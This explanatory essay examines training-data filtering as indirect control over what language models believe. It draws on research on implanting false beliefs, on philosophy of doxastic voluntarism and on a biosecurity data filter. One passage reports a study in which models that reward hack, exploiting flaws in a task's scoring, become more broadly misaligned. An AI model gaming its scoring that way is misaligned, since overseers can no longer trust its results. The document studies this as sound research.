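# Filtering training data as indirect control over what AI systems believe, and when it is legitimate

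## Language models, data filters and what counts as a belief

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Almost all the information a model can provide without looking it up comes from its corpus, the collection of text on which its developer trains it. Developers leave out spam and duplicates, and some also leave out whole subjects, such as methods for making biological weapons. These choices may affect what the model knows, what it takes to be true and how confident it is. Philosophers have long discussed how a parent, a school or a state can similarly shape someone's beliefs by choosing the evidence that person meets. Whether the comparison holds depends on how a model learns from text and on whether it has anything that should be called a belief.

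### How a model acquires its content

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts the next token. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" picks up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

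Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the numbers that govern these computations, known as parameters or weights. The model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next would be more probable another time. Over the whole corpus this amounts to a search for weights θ that make the following quantity small:

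L(θ) = − Σ log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ; θ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far, wₙ₊₁ is the token that follows, and the sum runs over every position in every document. If thousands of documents place New Orleans in Louisiana, training favours weights that encode the connection, because they predict those documents better. It favours weights that capture grammar, arithmetic and the usual plot of a detective novel for the same reason. No step in this process stores a fact where someone could later look it up.

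A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training, a set of later, smaller training stages, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Post-training mostly shapes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining, though it can also add or suppress content.

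Text in the prompt affects a model's answers without changing its weights, which normally stay fixed after release. A user's question, an uploaded document and the web pages that a search tool fetches all enter as context, and they affect answers only while they remain there. Filtering the training data therefore does not stop the model from using a search result on the excluded subject, but the search result does not fill the gap in the weights.

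Models also treat facts in the prompt differently from facts learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) put false facts into a marked slot in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured how often the model acted on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. For the unmodified model, the rate on simple questions was 0.09, because when it went along with a fact it almost always said where the fact came from. The model was then trained on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same slot. On facts not used in training, the rate rose to 0.86. Training can thus teach a model to treat what it reads in the prompt much like its own knowledge, but when a user pushed back, the model gave up these facts more often than facts it had been trained on directly.

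### What a data filter does

A data filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that excludes some texts, or parts of texts, from training. It deletes terms from the sum in the formula above, so it changes which predictions training rewards but does not edit the weights or tell the model what to say. Most filtering is for quality, since the web is full of advertising, copied pages and garbled text that waste computing power and make the model worse. Some is for legal reasons, because a corpus can contain personal data, copyrighted books and material that is a crime to possess. Safety filters are meant to remove knowledge that could help someone cause great harm. Filtering is political when a government demands, or a company prefers, a corpus without certain views or events. These motives can overlap, and a filter built for quality may have political effects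 that nobody planned.

### What it could mean for a model to believe something

On the most permissive account, a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, compare a belief to a hard drive, which can be made of metal platters or silicon chips and counts as a hard drive because of the job it does in a computer. They define a belief as an attitude of taking a proposition to be true, marked mainly by a disposition to reason and act in ways that make sense if the proposition is true. Beliefs can be all-or-nothing or come in degrees, called credences, from 0 to 1. They add that anyone who finds the word "belief" too strong can speak of "belief-like states" without weakening their argument much.

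Their main examples are single-purpose systems that score a patient's risk of disease or a borrower's risk of default. A language model produces text on all kinds of subjects and in many voices, so it is harder to say which of its dispositions count as beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a pragmatic view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The paper also points out that this view is awkward to apply, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to an entity tied to one conversation's memory instead of to the model in the abstract.

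Herrmann and Levinstein would rather look inside. Behaviour is weak evidence, they argue, because the usual way to find out what a person believes is to offer a bet, and a model cannot collect its winnings. Its internal vectors, on the other hand, are fully open to inspection. Researchers read them with a probe, a small separate program that takes a vector as input and outputs whether the model represents the sentence as true. For such an internal state to count as belief-like, it should meet four conditions, each a matter of degree:

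- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly match the facts.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers or plants.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces text. If researchers push the vector for a true sentence towards the "false" side, its answers should get worse.

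No single condition is enough for a language model's internal state to count as a belief. Earlier probes scored above 80% on accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that performance fell to between 40 and 60% when the test included sentences with "not", so the probes were not detecting truth.

Accuracy is the condition that causes trouble for filtered models. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, because developers control that evidence and could deceive a model completely, as Descartes's imagined demon deceives a thinker. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain why models succeed, but they concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially curated data. Every filtered corpus is curated to some degree, so a wrong answer on an excluded subject does not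 prove that the model lacks a belief about it. The model may have a false belief that is reasonable given the data that remained.

Sceptics reject or distrust talk of belief in language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against words such as "knows" and "believes", arguing that a bare model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some matters because doing so helped them reproduce. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) go further and argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading philosophical theories of representation. By contrast, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's sentences mean nothing because a model cannot have the right kind of intentions.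 It grants that readers can still gain true beliefs from them.

A subtler form of scepticism treats everything a chatbot says as performance. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. If a chatbot plays the game, reveals the object it was supposedly thinking of, and then generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In their view, a chatbot has no true voice underneath and is "role-play all the way down". They also discuss a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. A person who said so would hold an outdated belief, but they argue that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

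Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) concedes that there is little difference between role-play and authenticity when an assistant answers factual questions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) takes the opposing view that it is plausible the characters exist and have beliefs of their own, because ascribing beliefs to them predicts and explains what they do.

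Experiments can address part of this dispute. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures, then probed claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's presumed belief in the ether. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average reading for false sentences and 1 is the average for true ones. After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in 98% of checks, but the reading for the false claims rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training moved the reading by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may detect how likely a sentence is to occur instead of whether the model holds it to be true. Still,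 the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only play roles, because something beneath the role stays fairly constant, though heavier training can shift it.

To study filtering, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim when it has a stable disposition to treat the claim as true across wordings, tasks and inferences. This definition applies whether or not the model is conscious, and it excludes claims that the model asserts in one role but not in another.

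### How researchers measure belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most influential tests of this kind of stability in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant each of 24 false claims, of varying plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were about events shortly before that date. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and the last contained outright absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

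Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of getting a language model to treat a claim as true. The first stated the claim persuasively in the prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, altered the weights that link a subject to an attribute. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, a second model described a world in which the claim was true and wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news reports, papers and textbook passages. The target model then trained on these documents by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim at every opportunity.

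Two of the three properties tested were generality and robustness. To test generality, researchers gave models tasks that depended on a false claim without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most claims, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. Prompting and synthetic documents differed in robustness. Researchers told the model that it had been trained on a falsehood and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Models tended to abandon prompted claims but mostly kept those from synthetic documents, except for the absurd ones. Longer reasoning made little difference, with models changing sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

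The last property was internal representation. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from a prompt or from documents. A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together, and a probe trained specifically to distinguish true claims from implanted false ones. This probe detected most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before that.

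So implanting beliefs works best when the model knows the least that contradicts them, and it only partly works for absurd claims. The model with the altered law of gravity used the inverse cube in physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it, which makes this a poor sort of belief by the standard of coherence.

The models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief depended heavily on whether the documents agreed and varied in form, but not clearly on whether they attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that it was false weakened belief only in the absurd claims. Filtering can change the amount of text and how far it agrees, which affected the models' beliefs more than the sources and warnings a careful reader would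 consider. However, these experiments add concentrated text to a finished model, whereas a filter removes text before training, so they do not show how much removal achieves.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents after post-training makes it worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Qwen3-14B normally gives the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training on unrelated synthetic documents, it gave 53%. When the researchers instead trained the version from before post-training and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, the figure was 18%, so some of the damage comes from inserting content late. A pretraining filter acts early, and there is no reason to expect the same side effect from it.

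*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more worrying result about the behavioural tests of belief depth. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of solving the task. Models that learn to do this often start misbehaving in unrelated ways as well. A prompt saying that such exploits are acceptable during the exercise prevents the spread, so Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with the same message. The model passed the tests, but when it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. Documents that tied hacking to ethical stances not previously linked to it did steer later learning as intended. Passing the tests therefore shows that a model reasons from a claim and defends it, but not that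 the claim has displaced older associations, which may still govern how the model learns from further training.

Measuring credence requires a different method, because one answer cannot reveal a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's credence, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked 80 to 95% of cases correctly, but weaker models were much less consistent. This supports attributing credences to strong models, at least for yes-or-no questions of this kind.

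### Five things a filter can do to what a model believes

A filter can affect belief in five ways, which people easily confuse. One of the claims from Slocum and colleagues, about the drug Relyvrio, can illustrate all five. Relyvrio is a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it amid controversy, and it later left the market.

**Lacking a concept.** If a filter removes every document that mentions Relyvrio, the name is an unfamiliar string to the model, which can then hold no view about the drug's withdrawal, right or wrong. The model may still make claims about the drug. Nutter and colleagues found that unmodified models rate invented names, such as the drug name "tavoxidine", as probably fictional. A model would presumably treat a real drug missing from its training data the same way, and might tell a patient who asked about it that it does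 not exist.

**Not knowing a fact.** If the filter removes only the reports of the withdrawal, the model has the concept and knows about the approval, but not the withdrawal. Strictly speaking, an ignorant model has no settled disposition on the question. It either answers that it does not know or gives answers that vary with the wording. In practice, ignorance easily leads to error. Like the model that still names France as world champions, a model whose training data covers the approval but not the withdrawal is likely to answer that doctors can prescribe the drug.

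A filter that catches most reports of Relyvrio's withdrawal but misses some might lower a model's credence in the withdrawal from 0.95 to 0.6. Asked directly whether the drug was withdrawn, the model would still say "yes", so an audit that checks only for right answers would miss the change. The difference would show only in questions with something at stake, such as whether a clinic that needs to be 80% sure of the withdrawal should take Relyvrio off its list.

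**Holding a false belief.** Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. When asked in general terms how the FDA assesses drugs for rare nerve diseases, a model trained this way gave Relyvrio as an example and cited a "37% reduction in functional decline". Implanting the belief took thousands of added documents. A filter can't add documents, but it can leave a one-sided set, such as the hopeful early coverage without the later doubts. Agreement among documents was one of the things that made implanting beliefs work.

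A model's weights can hold a fact that the model does not report. Filtering the pretraining corpus is unlikely to cause this. Post-training is more likely to, for instance if developers remove every frank answer about withdrawn drugs from the examples that teach the model to be an assistant. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), a study of ten open models, reports that what a model learns to say about itself can change whether it says what it knows. A user who sees only the answers cannot distinguish a model that has the fact but does not report it from one that never read about the withdrawal. A probe of the model's internal vectors, or a task that depends on the fact without asking for it, may distinguish the two.

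## Control over belief through control of exposure

A filter can leave a model ignorant, unsure or mistaken, but how much control this gives the developer over the model's beliefs is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish degrees of control in a related case, where people try to change their own beliefs. Most deny that anyone can do this simply by deciding to, but nearly all accept that people can steer their beliefs by choosing what they read and whom they meet.

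### Why people cannot believe at will

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people have voluntary control over at least some of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), the dispute is mostly about direct control, the kind a person has over calling up a mental picture of a pine tree. Descartes took assent to be an act of the will, so he thought people had this control over their beliefs. Most philosophers now disagree, and many rely on a challenge from William Alston's 1988 paper *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification*. Suppose someone offers you $500 million to start believing, now, that the United States is still a British colony. You could not do it, however much you wanted the money. Alston gives an example from perception in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), remarking that when he sees a car coming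 down the street, he cannot choose whether to believe it.

Alston regarded our inability to believe at will as a fact about human psychology. Bernard Williams had tried to show something stronger, that no believer of any kind could believe at will, because beliefs aim at truth. *Deciding to Believe Redux* (Buckareff 2014) breaks his argument into steps. People who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether or not they were true. But if they knew a belief had come about this way, they could not still take it as a guide to how things are. So they could never know that they had acquired a particular belief at will, and Williams thought that anyone with this power would have to know they had it.

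Jonathan Bennett replied with an invented community, the Credamites, who occasionally will themselves to believe something and immediately forget doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* describes a Credamite who is ill, thinks that recovery is possible but unlikely, and knows that believing in it would improve her chances. She wills herself to believe that she will recover, forgets that she did, and sees nothing odd about her belief. Barbara Winters added that people might even remember choosing a belief, provided they had since found evidence for it. Winters defended the narrower claim that nobody can hold a belief while thinking that it arose and persists for reasons unrelated to its truth. This limit depends on what believers know about the origin of their beliefs, so it may not hold when somebody else has chosen those beliefs for them.

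Some philosophers still argue that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is balanced. Blake Roeber imagines walking towards a road sign that is blurry at first and eventually reads clearly as "Exit 15". He argues that at some point on the way, the evidence supports believing that the sign says "Exit 15" and withholding belief equally well, and the walker can choose. Alston had argued that in cases of this kind, people either find one side more likely after all or merely decide to act as if it were true. Even if Roeber is right, people can choose what to believe only when the evidence is finely balanced.

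Indirect control over belief is much less controversial. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, thought the idea of voluntary belief was contradictory, but he accepted that people have some indirect control over what they believe. Kant observed that people choose which grounds to look for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two everyday examples. Someone who walks into a dark room believes the light is off, and can change that belief by flipping the switch. Someone who hears that Paul David Hewson is one of the most popular singers of all time can look him up and discover he is the singer of U2.

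As the first case illustrates, people can control whether they believe a proposition if they control the evidence for and against it. Most people control little evidence outside their own homes, but the developer of a language model controls a great deal of what the model learns from. Unlike flipping the light switch, which changes the fact along with the evidence and so makes the new belief true, filtering training data changes only the evidence.

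### Alston's four grades of control

Alston (1988) distinguishes four grades of control. The highest is basic control, which people have over actions like raising an arm that they can do without first doing something else. Someone who adopted the belief about the British colony just by deciding to would be exercising basic control.

Below this comes non-basic immediate control, which people have over things they can do right away by doing something else, such as opening a door. It depends partly on the world, since the door's hinges have to work. If you are holding a book, you have this control over whether you form a belief about the first word on page 3, but not over which word you will believe it to be. Alston argued that looking for evidence in general gives people control, at most, over whether they come to hold some view on a question, and not over which view. Richard Feldman objected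 that you have immediate control over whether you believe your office lights are off, because you can turn them off. The usual reply is that this is true but of limited importance, because it works only for facts that a person can easily change.

People have long-range control over something when they can bring it about through a series of actions over weeks or years, with other activities in between, as when they learn an instrument or lower their blood pressure. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course on the norms of belief, lists the methods Alston considered for controlling belief this way: choosing what evidence to look at and which considerations to dwell on, seeking out believers and avoiding doubters, and, if need be, hypnotism. Someone who wanted to believe their country's war was just might read only domestic newspapers and stop seeing friends who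 opposed the war.

The lowest grade, indirect influence, includes all the ways people affect their beliefs without aiming at a particular belief. Someone who decides to spend more time with relatives whose politics differ from theirs may find their own views shifting, though they only wanted to see their family. Becoming more curious or more careful with evidence also changes what a person believes over the years.

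Pascal's advice to the unbeliever falls between long-range control and influence. Pascal argued in his wager that it is prudent to believe in God, because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is small. He advised people who accepted this argument but still did not believe to act as believers do, attending mass and taking holy water, in the hope that belief would follow. An unbeliever who takes this advice works towards a specific belief through a sustained series of actions, as in long-range control. But the method may well fail, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "influence" is the better word for such unreliable power over one's own beliefs.

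Alston doubted that people have long-range control over their beliefs, since these methods so rarely produce the intended belief. As *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* points out, this assumes that someone who has control over a thing usually succeeds when they try. The assumption looks too strict, because most people would say they have some control over their weight even if their last three diets failed. But without some requirement of success, there would be no difference between controlling a belief and merely affecting it. The handout also argues that Alston's line between immediate and long-range control conflates how long a process takes with whether the actions cause the result or constitute it. Writing a dissertation takes years, but the writing does not cause the dissertation in the way that dieting causes weight loss. This matters less for belief, since reading and going to mass can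 only cause a belief.

Pascal's case shows that a person can aim at a belief without reliably producing it, and the reverse is also possible. When a couple move abroad for work, their children will almost certainly grow up taking the new country's customs for granted, even if the parents have no views about what the children should think. Under Alston's scheme, this is influence because nobody intended the result, though it is more dependable than most deliberate attempts to persuade. A filter that a developer built only to remove badly written text could shape a model's beliefs in the same way, so "influence" does not imply a weak effect.

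### Answering a question and managing a mind

Alston's grades describe how quickly and dependably a person can bring about a belief. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) starts from the reasons for believing something. Suppose your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe him innocent, but it has no bearing on whether he did it. Hieronymi calls such reasons extrinsic. Reasons that bear on whether the belief is true are constitutive, because to find them convincing is to have the belief. If the extrinsic reason convinces you, you end up with a different belief, that it would be good to believe the butler innocent.

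People exercise *evaluative control* when they answer a question for themselves. Someone who thinks the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes, and then learns that they must leave at rush hour, will reconsider how long it takes. In reaching a new answer they change their belief, and no further step is needed. In *Attitudinal Control*, McHugh likewise describes the control people exercise when they revise their beliefs directly for reasons, and argues that it is in some respects more fundamental than control over action.

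People have *managerial control* over things they can move or alter to suit their purposes, such as cars and coffee cups. They can also exercise it over their own minds. Suppose you can't sleep because you are worried about whether your friends got home through a storm. Your wish to sleep gives you an extrinsic reason to believe they are safe, and you can act on it by phoning them. That wish justifies the call, but only what you learn from the call can justify the belief. Philosophers have also imagined cruder methods, such as a pill that produces a belief and erases the memory of taking it.

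Hieronymi argues that believing at will is impossible because it would mean settling one question with reasons that bear only on another. On this account, even the Credamites do not believe at will, but only manage their own minds very quickly. Kieran Setiya objected that the argument would also rule out intending at will, and Hieronymi accepts that it does. For example, a leader may see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, yet see no reason to actually retaliate. To acquire the intention, the leader would have to take some action, such as rigging the country's bombs to explode at home unless someone launches them at the attacker.

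Hieronymi argues that managing a belief is a form of control, even though nobody can produce a belief in themselves without coming to take it as true. On this view, control always works through limits of this sort. People can handle cups only because cups behave in regular ways, and they can plan to produce a belief because they know what it takes to have one. This implies that a person who weighs evidence well is in one respect easier to manage, because anyone who can choose the evidence can predict what that person will conclude.

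### Influence and responsibility for belief

People blame one another for beliefs, which seems unfair if nobody can believe at will. In a 2017 book, Rik Peels bases responsibility on influence instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person believes something responsibly if they had control over the factors that influenced the belief and either violated no intellectual obligation in forming it or had an excuse. Someone who passes on a rumour without checking it can therefore be blamed for believing it, even though they could not have dropped the belief at will.

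Alston had already raised the main difficulty for accounts of this type. A person can meet every obligation to seek and consider evidence and still end up with a badly grounded belief, so being blameless does not show that a belief is justified. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* answers that blamelessness and justification need not coincide, even for someone who thinks that only truth ultimately matters. Utilitarians, similarly, think that only happiness ultimately matters, but they rarely measure blame by how much happiness an act directly produced. A conscientious reader may be wrong about a great deal because the library is badly stocked, without being to blame.

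*In defense of doxastic blame* (Rettler, 2017) argues that it makes sense to blame someone for a belief only if they can recognise their reasons as reasons and deliberately start examining them. To blame someone is to demand that they acknowledge a mistake, which they can't do without this ability. Rettler calls it indirect reflective control. It requires an intention to reflect, but no intention to arrive at any particular belief. Sensitivity to evidence is not enough, since dogs and small children have it. A child who believes that the actor she is hugging at Disneyland really is Mickey Mouse needs correcting, but nobody resents her for it.

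Hilary Kornblith has collected evidence that reflection often does little good. Shoppers, for example, tend to prefer items further to the right on a shelf, and thinking harder about their preference does not reveal the cause. Reflection can also make people more confident in an existing belief without improving it. Rettler accepts that people should not be blamed where reflection cannot help, as when someone trusts one toothpaste over another because of where the shop put it. Other studies suggest that reflection sometimes helps, for instance that people solve problems better when they expect to have to explain their reasoning.

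Rettler also tests whether blame for a belief requires reflection by considering someone who cannot reflect but owns a "doxastic hat", which makes her believe in line with her evidence whenever she wears it. Rettler argues that others could not blame her for the beliefs she forms with the hat off, because without reflection she could not understand why she ought to wear it.

### When someone else controls the exposure

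All these theories concern people's control over their own beliefs. To see what changes when someone else is in control, suppose that Pascal's unbeliever tries to acquire a belief in God by moving into a monastery, where he will meet only devout people and read only devotional books. Two devout parents leave their infant daughter in the same monastery so that she will come to believe in God too. The method is much the same, since the unbeliever and the parents can't insert the belief directly and can only arrange what he or she will encounter. Alston's two tests also apply to both cases, because each has a particular belief as its goal and uses a method that may be more or less reliable.

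In *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Alston argues that even if people had far more long-range control over their beliefs than they do, that control could not give them a duty to believe something at a given moment. It could at most give them a duty to take the steps that would probably lead to the belief. Likewise, the parents are responsible for choosing the monastery, and a developer is responsible for what it removes from the corpus, whatever beliefs result.

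Unlike the unbeliever, the daughter does not know what the arrangement is for. Whenever he feels some conviction, he can suspect that it comes from his own plan and has nothing to do with whether God exists. Williams and Winters described this obstacle, and the Credamites needed a special power of forgetting to get around it, but the daughter has nothing to forget. Hieronymi notes that an artificially produced belief need not make a person irrational as long as they meet no reason to doubt it, including information about how they acquired it. Arranging that for oneself would take a fanciful pill, but the daughter's parents only have to keep the purpose of the arrangement from her.

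Unlike the unbeliever, the daughter also starts without an outlook that opposes the belief. The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures argued that people cannot will themselves into a belief because their existing outlook, with all their other beliefs and desires, stands in the way. A pretraining filter likewise acts before the model has settled views that could interfere with it, whereas a developer who retrains a finished model has to work against what it has already learned.

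Finally, the unbeliever can leave or send for other books. Accounts that base responsibility on influence depend on people having such options. According to Peels, we would not hold people responsible for beliefs they had no influence over. The infant has no such options, and a model in training cannot look for a text that its developer left out. If so, responsibility for what the infant and the model come to believe would lie largely with whoever arranged the exposure.

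In arguing for religious toleration, John Locke held that a ruler cannot usefully punish people for their religious beliefs, because people cannot change what they believe at will, even under force. This is a reason against threats, but Locke also allowed that people affect their beliefs by gathering evidence and directing their attention. A ruler who controls what evidence is available can therefore influence beliefs without forcing anyone to assent.

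A corpus differs from a monastery in two respects. The daughter in the monastery will see and hear things that nobody chose to show her, and she may meet a novice with doubts, whereas a model in pretraining on text is exposed only to the corpus. The monks could also read every book in their library, but no developer can read a corpus of trillions of words. Developers therefore have nearly complete control over what a model is exposed to, but only rough knowledge of what that material contains.

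### Questions for grading control over another's beliefs

Alston's taxonomy suggests asking first whether the person in control aims at a particular belief. For filters, this requires distinguishing a belief from the lack of one. Alston tended to conflate the two, and *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* objects that being able not to believe a proposition is different from being able to believe its opposite. A developer who removes virology papers wants the model to lack certain knowledge and may not care what false beliefs it forms instead. A government that has every report of a massacre removed may want the model to believe that nothing happened. In these cases, only the government aims at a belief in the strict sense. A filter meant only to keep the model from knowing something can succeed completely without amounting to long-range control over what the model believes instead.

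It can be hard to establish how reliably controlling what a person reads changes what they believe, since nobody can live the same life twice with different books. With models, researchers can train one on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then compare them. They need this comparison because a belief the model would have formed anyway is not evidence of control. Researchers should also judge reliability separately from intent, so that they don't overlook reliable effects that nobody intended.

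It is harder to judge whether the effect passes through the believer's own weighing of evidence. Hieronymi's pill bypasses that weighing. A one-sided library leaves it intact but determines what there is to weigh, so the reader may reason well to a conclusion that someone else chose. For a model, the answer may differ between training and use. No step in pretraining requires the model to assess whether a document is right, and in tests by Slocum and colleagues, notices that a document was false made little difference. A finished model, however, can compare claims and revise an answer when a user gives it reasons. This is at least the sensitivity to reasons that Rettler attributes to children. Whether it amounts to more depends on how much of the model's apparent reflection affects its conclusions.

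Alston's grades do not cover whether anyone can undo the result, which matters much more when someone else has the control. The unbeliever who regrets his decision can leave the monastery. A daughter whose reading is controlled in a similar way may leave at twenty, if she learns that there is anything worth reading outside. Bennett's Credamites, on learning that they once willed themselves to believe something, either reject the news or lose the belief, whereas the models that Slocum and colleagues trained mostly kept theirs. Text in a prompt helps only for one conversation, so a lasting correction normally takes further training. Only someone with access to the weights can do that, and for many models that is the developer who chose the filter.

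## How filters choose what to remove, and what they remove by mistake

A training corpus is too large for people to read, so they write rules for a filter and a computer applies them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in unusual detail. They wanted language models that know little about biological weapons, so they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the text that the filter kept.

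### From target to threshold

O'Brien and colleagues first had to decide what counted as dangerous. As a proxy, they used harmless knowledge that lies close to dangerous knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice exam called WMDP-Bio. The experts who made the exam had also collected 24,453 research papers on its subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien's team used the first set as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep. Choosing this target was a value judgement, because the exam covers subjects with peaceful uses, such as viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies.

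The part of the filter that takes the least compute is a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a text as suspect. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out scientific terms from the exam-related papers and checked whether each term pointed to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in the exam-related ones, which left 6,178 terms. Some are as narrow as "subgenus sarbecovirus", but the list also contains "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The same method could target any subject with its own vocabulary, including writing about AI.

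Any document with two or more of these terms went on to a second check. In the main corpus of 410 million documents, 8.42% did so, and the rest stayed in without further review.

The second check is a classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The experts had labelled only scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web pages. For ordinary web text, Llama's answers to the researchers' prompt therefore determined what counted as dangerous. Labelling is a value judgement even when a program does it, because someone writes the prompt and decides that the answers are good enough.

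The classifier splits each document into chunks and scores each chunk between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of documents in the last phase of pretraining, a phase richer in scientific text. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

The threshold reflects how much harmless text a developer will give up to catch one more dangerous document, so it too is a value judgement. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a developer who set the threshold at 0.5 would be treating a missed dangerous document and a wrongly removed harmless one as equally bad. At 0.0105, one missed document would count as much as 94 wrong removals. O'Brien and colleagues did not calculate the threshold this way, but they deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. They also tried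 a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged.

Removing so many biology papers could leave a model worse at science because it had trained on less of it. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Building the classifier and applying both checks throughout pretraining took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The blocklist, a simple word search, cleared more than nine documents in ten, so the classifier had to process only the rest.

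### Why most removals can be mistakes

A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it flags that are targets. In tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, but its precision was only 58% on documents from the exam's collections and 44% when the researchers added web pages.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose that a corpus has 500 million documents and that 0.1% of them, or 500,000, are targets. A filter catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. It removes 475,000 targets, but 1% of the other 499.5 million documents is about 5 million, and it removes those as well. Only about 9% of what it removes was meant to go, and 25,000 targets stay in the corpus. In general, if p is the share of targets in the corpus, r is the recall and f is the share of other documents that the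 filter wrongly flags:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For half the removals in this example to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

Putting a blocklist in front of the classifier improves precision. Suppose the blocklist sends the classifier 98% of the targets and 8.42% of all documents. Targets then make up about 1.2% of the documents the classifier receives, instead of 0.1%, and the same error rates would give a precision of 53%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the blocklist passes on the documents that most resemble targets, and a classifier is likely to make more mistakes with those.

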